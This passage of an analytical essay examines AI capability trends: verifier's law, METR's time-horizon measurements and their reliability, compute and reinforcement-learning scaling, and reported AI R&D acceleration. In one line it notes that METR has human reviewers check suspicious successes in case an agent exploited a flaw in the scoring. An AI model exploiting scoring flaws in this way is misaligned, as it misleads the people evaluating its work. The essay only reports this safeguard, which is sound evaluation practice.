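Coding and mathematics had a further advantage: a computer can check the answers, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this "verifier's law". According to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison (2025) quotes, lists what an AI needs in order to practice something. It has to be able to start again, make a great many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Some tasks meet these conditions much better than others:

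| Task | Records of people doing it | Can it start again? | Many quick attempts? | Automatic score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | plentiful | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixing a bug that existing tests detect | plentiful | yes | yes | yes |
| Writing a legal argument | plentiful | yes | yes | no |
| Running a company for a year | scarce | no | no | late and disputable |
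| Folding laundry with a real robot | scarce | after someone unfolds it | no | possible |

A model can write millions of legal arguments, but it has no immediate way to find out which ones are good. A company's results arrive late and depend on many things other than its manager's decisions. A camera could check how well a real robot folds laundry, but the robot can't fold any faster to get more practice.

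Data and scores also depend on each other. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) argues that neither human data nor reinforcement learning from scratch would have been enough on its own to build the leading models of 2025. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model must sometimes succeed before it can improve. If training on human data has given it a 10% success rate, it gets about ten successes to learn from in a hundred attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it needs a million on average to get one. A developer who lacks data can sometimes use more compute to run the extra attempts, provided that they run inside a computer. If each attempt takes a real robot ten minutes, a million take 19 years of robot time.

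### Did anyone test the paradox?

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, which would require comparing how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Researchers discuss the tasks that interest them and pay little attention to those that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. The tasks they discuss are therefore mostly easy for one and hard for the other.

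A made-up example shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks: 100 easy for both people and AI, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for AI. Across all 400, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are uncorrelated. But if researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and AI differ, and only 10 that are easy for both and 10 that are hard for both, the correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.82. The paradox then appears solely because of which tasks researchers chose to discuss.

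This is a serious problem for the popular version of the paradox and a smaller one for Erdil's. Erdil compares tasks that people can do, which excludes predicting stock prices, and ranks them by evolutionary history and available data, not simply by how hard people find them. His forecasts can be wrong, as they would have been if robots had replaced plumbers while AI still struggled with algebra. In Patel's interview, Besiroglu also said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar video game released after its training would count substantially against the pair's expectation that full automation of remote work is decades away.

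Judging brightness is still a problem for Erdil's argument, because animals have needed to do it for hundreds of millions of years, yet a few lines of code can do it. Erdil could answer that evolution soon ran out of ways to improve this skill. But to forecast anything from that, we would have to know beforehand which old skills evolution kept improving. We can't identify them by the gap between the median person and the best, because that gap is small for both judging brightness and grasping.

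Narayanan also doubts that AI can acquire abstract reasoning as a separate skill, without the older abilities that underlie it. Reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks, but they failed outside closed worlds with complete rules. The essay suggests that AI lags in law because nobody can check legal arguments quickly, and in medicine because the world's medical knowledge is itself limited. Progress in mathematics and software is consistent with this, since a computer can check much of the work in both. A better test will be progress in research whose results can be judged only by experts or after a long time.

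### What the explanations imply about compute

Computer vision was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but in about 2012 AI became much better at recognizing objects. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, and that the breakthrough required graphics chips. Object recognition therefore had a high threshold, and the decades of poor results did not mean that it had a low slope.

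The evolutionary argument does not show whether the remaining skills are similar. It ranks tasks without estimating how much compute any of them needs. An inferior learning method could raise the compute threshold a hundredfold, or it could reduce the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, come closest to measuring how much different abilities improve with model size. They gave 230 models 1,503 questions on twelve abilities, from knowing that a hidden object still exists to understanding how a mechanism works, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the number of parameters. For seven of the nine abilities that children develop earlier, accuracy improved significantly less with model size than it did for the later abilities. Accuracy at seeing a scene from someone else's viewpoint fell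 as models got larger.

The low-hanging-fruit view predicts this pattern, but a shortage of suitable data could also produce it. If captions rarely describe what another person can see, a larger model trained on captions gets no extra examples to learn from. Li and colleagues also measured parameters rather than training compute, and the models they tested are now well out of date. Extra inference compute has given mixed results. Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning barely helped on their visual puzzles, but AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of them.

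Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at jobs such as compiling a research report. Erdil concludes that if this advantage keeps shrinking, running AI on the next tasks will take at least about as much compute as a human brain uses. But engineers have had some seventy years to speed up computer arithmetic, while the report-writing agent Erdil cites, OpenAI's Deep Research, was only a few months old. A fairer test would compare AI and people on each task at the time AI first mastered it.

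In Patel's interview, Besiroglu estimates that AI has gained roughly one major new capability for every thousandfold increase in training compute, first game playing, then language, then reasoning and code. Besiroglu thinks that perhaps three or four more tenfold increases are possible before spending on compute takes up a sizable share of world output. At the past rate, that would be enough for only one more capability. Three more, such as long-term coherence, autonomy and full use of images and sound, would take nine tenfold increases. The count is loose, since someone could easily divide the past decade into more or fewer capabilities, but it shows how progress could slow simply because compute becomes unaffordable, even if later capabilities are no harder than earlier ones.

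The compute needed to find a missing algorithm would be harder to estimate. Erdil assumes that finding learning methods as good as the brain's will take somewhere between the compute already used on AI, perhaps 10^30 FLOP, and 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the fifteen steps, a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true chance could be much higher because developers can also make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The discovery would come all at once, so it would be hard to predict from a trend line fitted to earlier results.

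Developers can buy the data that robots lack. Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as a problem of sparse data, and its robots learned most of Holson's tasks from under nine hours of recordings each because the underlying model had already trained on many other robot tasks. An ordinary vision-language model given the new recordings without that earlier training completed none of the tasks. But the cost of buying enough data may rise quickly. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make a robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. If so, robot skills could have a low slope even though developers can buy the data.

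Feedback is harder to buy than recordings. Companies can pay lawyers to grade legal arguments, but people will never grade them as fast as a computer checks code. Spending more doesn't let developers learn the outcome of a year-long project in a week, so for such work they have to rely on early signs of success or on skills that carry over from shorter tasks.

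## Do longer tasks yield as steadily as short ones did?

If slow feedback makes long projects hard to train for, AI's progress should slow as tasks get longer. The best evidence comes from METR, which has estimated the length of the software tasks that models released since 2019 can handle. So far that length has grown faster as the tasks have become longer, although the measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks.

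### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, because longer tasks generally need more steps, and AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many together. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. An AI that succeeds is typically several times faster than the expert, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours.

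According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the mean is two hours.

AI agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and each agent attempts each task six times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and human reviewers check suspicious successes in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve for each model:

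log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a stronger model, and β measures how much success falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. The curve gives it these chances of success:

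| Human time for the task | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

These are averages over many tasks, and on any one two-hour task the model may do much better or much worse than 50%. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts ended with all successes or all failures. If the attempts had been independent and had succeeded at the rates METR's kind of curve predicts, only about 60% would have. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

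METR also deliberately excludes some kinds of long work. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. But every task is self-contained and has clear criteria for success. The people METR times are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would probably be quicker.

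### From two seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the main points in the series. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
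| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 120-fold in 49 months, doubling about every 7.1 months. It doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing pairs of models is cruder than fitting a line through all of them, and METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. But even if the true figure were 5 hours, the horizon would have doubled every 4.8 months since o1.

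In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had calculated that AI would reach 40-hour tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

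A doubling time converts into yearly growth by the formula 2^(12 / months). A doubling every seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold. Developers were also using several times more compute each year, so these rates don't show how much compute each doubling required.

It is less clear whether the trend is still speeding up. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 (METR, 2026). The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies within that interval. For models released since 2024 alone, METR had calculated 89 days, which is shorter than the November figure. The two estimates use different tasks and models, so we can't conclude that progress slowed, but the update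 doesn't show further acceleration either.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend line. The table below projects Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon from November 2025 to the end of 2026, 13 months later, using four of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original estimate) | 3.3-fold | 18 hours |
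| 131 days (models since 2023) | 6.9-fold | 41 hours |
| 3.6 months (November update) | 10-fold | 61 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17-fold | 109 hours |

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that slightly because recent models might have been improving faster.

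Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, and by March 5 Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative. The new model's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was noisy, but METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Other AI agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

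If a working week means 40 hours, the November result is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and the year isn't over. Still, the measured horizon grew faster in 2026 than the long-run trend, though by November it remained below the fastest recent trend.

### How much do the longest measurements tell us?

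Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR introduced in January, only 31 take people eight hours or more. The longest takes about 30 hours, so even fewer must take more than 16. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the human times in the whole set came from an expert because METR could not get a usable measurement.

The curve can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough tasks in the set. Once the model passes most of the hardest tasks, the upper limit of the estimate becomes very uncertain. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an early estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

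Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and METR typically collects about four attempts per task. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. If people took twice as long on every task as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's analysis to allow for small samples, failed human attempts and guessed times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people's times could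 have moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger experts on harder tasks. Those experts would finish the long tasks faster than the people who timed the short ones would have, so METR would underestimate both how long those tasks take and how fast the horizon grows. Guesses about how long the longest tasks take could be wrong in either direction.

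The choice of tasks has already affected the measured growth rate. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old set and 131 with the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The intervals for the two rates overlap, but changes like this could explain much of the apparent difference in pace between reports.

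### Is each doubling an equal step?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 AI models using item-response theory, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They replaced log₂(t), where t is the human time, with a flexible curve that can rise faster at some task lengths than at others. To guard against fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Both versions of their model predicted better than the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy.

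As tasks get longer, difficulty rises almost in a straight line over most of the range, but it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Part of the trend may therefore be an artifact. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 40 minutes, so most of the growth between them fell in the flat region. But growth sped up after models crossed that region, when it should have slowed if the region were responsible for the fast recent pace. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, then about every 3.4 months. Allowing for the flat region makes the later speed-up look larger.

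Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly from the results, without converting it into human time. When they stretched and shifted this ability scale to fit METR's horizons, the two sets of estimates were almost identical. All their methods give nearly the same success curves for the strongest models.

Their analysis also provides some evidence on whether long tasks have a lower slope. METR's usual method gives each model its own β. A simpler version gives every model the same β, so an improvement in a model raises the log-odds of success equally on tasks of every length. Long tasks then follow the same S-curve as short ones but start later, like Task B in the earlier example, whereas Task C improves more slowly throughout. The single-β version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. This is only moderate support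 for the Task B pattern, because a formula with fewer adjustable numbers can predict better even when the true β differs a little between models. The comparison also concerns improvement from one model to the next, not with each tenfold increase in compute.

The time a task takes humans is still not a true scale of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that to tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling, we would need a unit that always stands for the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of "hotter". He thinks no existing measure of AI has one. So the exponential growth in the length of software tasks AI completes doesn't show that its capability has grown exponentially.

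The task set that Nguyen and Fithian studied ends at 30 hours. They point out that the relation between time and difficulty could flatten again or become unusually steep beyond that point, and that the usual straight-line method would not reveal either change.

### Do very long tasks split into shorter ones?

Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game has parts, but whoever programs the rules keeps having to adjust the graphics. A month's work on a shop's website is easier to divide, because people can write a design document and give the checkout page and the inventory panel to different programmers. Projects that take years of labor almost always consist of smaller pieces.

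If large projects could be divided perfectly into smaller tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. One agent could manage the plan while others did the pieces and kept records for the agents that came next. Longer projects would still need more compute, since more agents would have to run for longer, but the individual agents wouldn't need to be more capable.

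Cotra thinks dividing a large project into pieces probably won't fully work. People on such a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, including things the written plan leaves out. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But Cotra thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Cotra is unsure how far this will go.

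One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has made a related proposal, which is to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would. A project that can easily be split among many people would then count as short even if it required years of labor. AI's horizon might grow more slowly under this measure than it does on METR's chart, because some of the longest tasks AI has completed would no longer count as long.

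The argument applies best to work with a clear specification, where someone can check each piece before the next begins. Cotra suggests that a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task. The same may be true of someone looking for a worthwhile research question, since it can take months to learn whether an early decision was good.

### Time horizons outside software

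In 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains and found that horizons outside software also grew exponentially, at rates broadly similar to software's, but differed greatly in length at any given date. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were far shorter than those for software, mathematics or science questions, but grew at a similar rate. Horizons for Tesla's self-driving grew more slowly. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

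If two domains' horizons grow at the same rate, a gap between them matters less than it may seem. A domain whose horizon is 50 times shorter than software's needs 5.6 doublings to reach software's current level, which takes a little over three years at seven months per doubling, or 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling. A slower growth rate has a much larger effect over time because the gap keeps widening.

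The recent speed-up may also cover fewer kinds of task than the long-run trend. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

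In some domains, a task's length is a poor measure of its difficulty. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time a person needed barely predicted whether AI succeeded. A question may take a person an hour just because the video lasts an hour. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of tasks from the labor market. So we can't infer from a long horizon in software how long a task AI can do in an office. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports much shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

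Even within software, METR found in follow-up work that AI agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Its original study had already found that they did worse on messier tasks. The steady growth is therefore best established for long tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. On these tasks, the slowdown predicted by the low-hanging-fruit view had not appeared by November 2026.

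## How much of the steady progress was bought with more compute?

METR's chart could show steady progress even if each doubling of the time horizon took a larger multiple of compute than the one before, as long as compute grew fast enough. To check whether longer tasks are getting harder per unit of compute, we have to compare the growth of the horizon with the growth of compute.

### Converting years into compute

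Suppose the horizon rises as a power of training compute:

horizon = constant × compute^p

If both grow exponentially, p is the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of the horizon. When compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every 6 months. On METR's original estimate the horizon doubled every 7 months, so p is 6/7, or 0.86. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months, which means about tenfold growth a year, gives 6/3.6, or 1.67. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months and both exponents are lower:

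| Horizon doubles every | Compute grows | p | Tenfold compute multiplies the horizon by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | fourfold a year | 0.86 | 7.2 |
| 7 months | fivefold a year | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| 3.6 months | fourfold a year | 1.67 | 46 |
| 3.6 months | fivefold a year | 1.44 | 28 |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth runs from fourfold to sixfold. At sixfold, the exponents would be 0.66 and 1.29.

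p roughly doubled, whereas it should have fallen if longer tasks had become harder per unit of compute. The calculation assumes that compute grew at the same rate in both periods, which is hard to check because few developers now publish their training compute. But if p had stayed at 0.74, training compute would have had to grow about 22-fold a year to produce the faster trend. That is very unlikely, since according to Epoch AI the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

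Compute may also soon grow more slowly. Part of its growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, annual growth in compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster.

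### Separating compute from better methods

The exponent p credits compute with everything that improved alongside it, including training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate the two by multiplying training compute by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Doubling that factor has the same effect as doubling compute, so the growth rates add up:

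horizon doublings a year = γ × (compute doublings a year + algorithm doublings a year)

Here γ is the return to compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, which is 1.8 doublings, and fivefold annual growth in compute adds another 2.3. METR's original trend is 1.7 horizon doublings a year, and dividing that by the sum of the other two gives a γ of about 0.42. At that value, ten times the compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon only 2.6 times as long. The estimates by Ho and colleagues described earlier imply a horizon about four times as long.

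To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly. A single slope fitted both families well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for how each developer had divided compute between model size and data removed part of the levelling. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive.

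They also argue that better algorithms depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower compute growth from about 2028, which moves the model's forecast for AI that can complete half of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. They assume that experiments limit progress and that more research labor wouldn't help, so the forecast leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up progress by doing research.

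Ho and colleagues tried to measure algorithmic progress directly by looking for later models that either matched an earlier model's capability with less training compute or exceeded it with about the same amount. They had too few earlier models to tell whether the gains depend on how much compute a developer uses.

One study estimated that algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Individually, most components saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older design, and they estimated that other innovations raised efficiency by less than another factor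 of ten at small scale.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models. The LSTM, the design it replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the estimated ratio is 77. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 (measured in logarithms) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The value of both depends on scale. But their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation.

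If they are right, we can't neatly divide past progress into a share for compute and a share for algorithms. The transformer was a new method, but much of its advantage appeared only because developers then used far more compute. Estimates that credit the whole advantage to algorithms would make progress look less dependent on compute than it was.

The recent speed-up is also hard to explain with ordinary algorithmic progress. If γ stayed at 0.42 and compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms would have had to improve about fiftyfold a year for the horizon to double every 3.6 months. Developers must have changed something else, and the most obvious candidate is the introduction of reasoning models.

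### What did reasoning models gain from longer answers?

Reasoning models get much more reinforcement learning after pretraining (the initial training on text) than earlier models did, and they also reason at length before they answer. Their better scores could therefore come from the extra training or from the extra compute they use when answering.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model it was probably built on, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its output and drew a line through them to estimate what it would score if it wrote no more than the older model did. He credits any improvement over the older model at that length to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning.

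| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Two analysts at Epoch AI had earlier divided the gain about equally between training and thinking. They switched off the reasoning model's thinking and credited the remaining improvement to training. But even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so some of that improvement came from longer answers.

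Most of the gain from longer reasoning also depended on reinforcement learning, as Ord accepts, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without that training. Separating the gain from training and the gain from longer reasoning matters mainly for cost, because a developer pays for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. If another gain of the same size took another 30-fold increase in length, each answer would use 900 times as many tokens as the original model's.

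More reinforcement learning may be an even less efficient way to get the same gain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

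Developers could afford such increases because they initially used so little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. A second tenfold increase then multiplies the total by 1.8, and a third multiplies it by 5.5.

Developers can also generally trade inference compute against training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that cutting training compute by 90% requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same result. This ratio varies by task. Larger models gain more from each additional token on hard, long tasks, so for the work AI still can't do, inference is probably a poor substitute for training.

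### How solid are the estimates for reinforcement learning?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reasoning models improve largely by producing longer outputs, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total price fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

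The decline in price helps people who can wait, but anyone who wants the newest capability still has to pay the initial price. The decline may also be overstated if cheap models do better on benchmarks than in real work.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. In one comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If the reinforcement learning slope on OpenAI's chart also doubled, a tenfold increase in training compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

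The newer method came from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the early results accurately predicted the later ones, which suggests that the returns are regular enough to forecast. But methods differed in the maximum performance they approached, and some that did better with little compute did worse with more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics, larger models learn more efficiently, though the advantage levels off. At first the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the largest one for the same compute because it could complete more training steps.

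So the gain from more reinforcement learning depends on the method, the model and the tasks. Ord's figure is best read as an estimate for OpenAI's early methods on mathematics. None of these experiments measured how much reinforcement learning it takes to double a time horizon.

### Has the fast trend slowed down?

Reinforcement learning started as a small part of total training compute, and its compute can grow much faster than the total only while that part stays small. Once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. Ord cited a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that xAI already used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. If the fast trend since 2024 came mainly from the shift of compute to reinforcement learning, progress should slow down in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons perhaps doubling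 every seven months again.

The timing of the speed-up fits this explanation. In the Epoch AI study described earlier, the best forecasts for the three measures that sped up came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute within the same few months, so we can't tell from the timing which one mattered more.

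By late 2026 the slowdown hadn't shown up in the main measures. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half the old one. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI still described that rise as a straight line in November.

Data from inside Anthropic suggest that progress there has sped up further. METR studied the data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) According to Mowshowitz, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3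 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone also fit a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this hard to believe.

This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but it doesn't refute the argument about the cost of reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase may now add less or cost far more than it did in 2024, with AI's help in research making up the difference. That help also uses inference compute, which the usual totals for training runs leave out. If companies run AI researchers on a growing share of their chips, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms again comes from using more compute.

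METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on training compute and reinforcement learning, which could help separate these effects. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore still can't calculate the return to compute for the newest models.

Progress may also be slower on messier work. Naam reports that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But four months is a short period, and growth can fall below the fast trend without returning to the old one.

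### Do longer tasks cost more relative to human wages?

Even if training compute explains little of the recent speed-up, AI could be completing longer tasks only because people pay more for each attempt. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) examines this with a METR chart of how each agent's time horizon rises with its budget per task. Ord divides the budget by the horizon to get the agent's cost for each hour a person would need to do the task.

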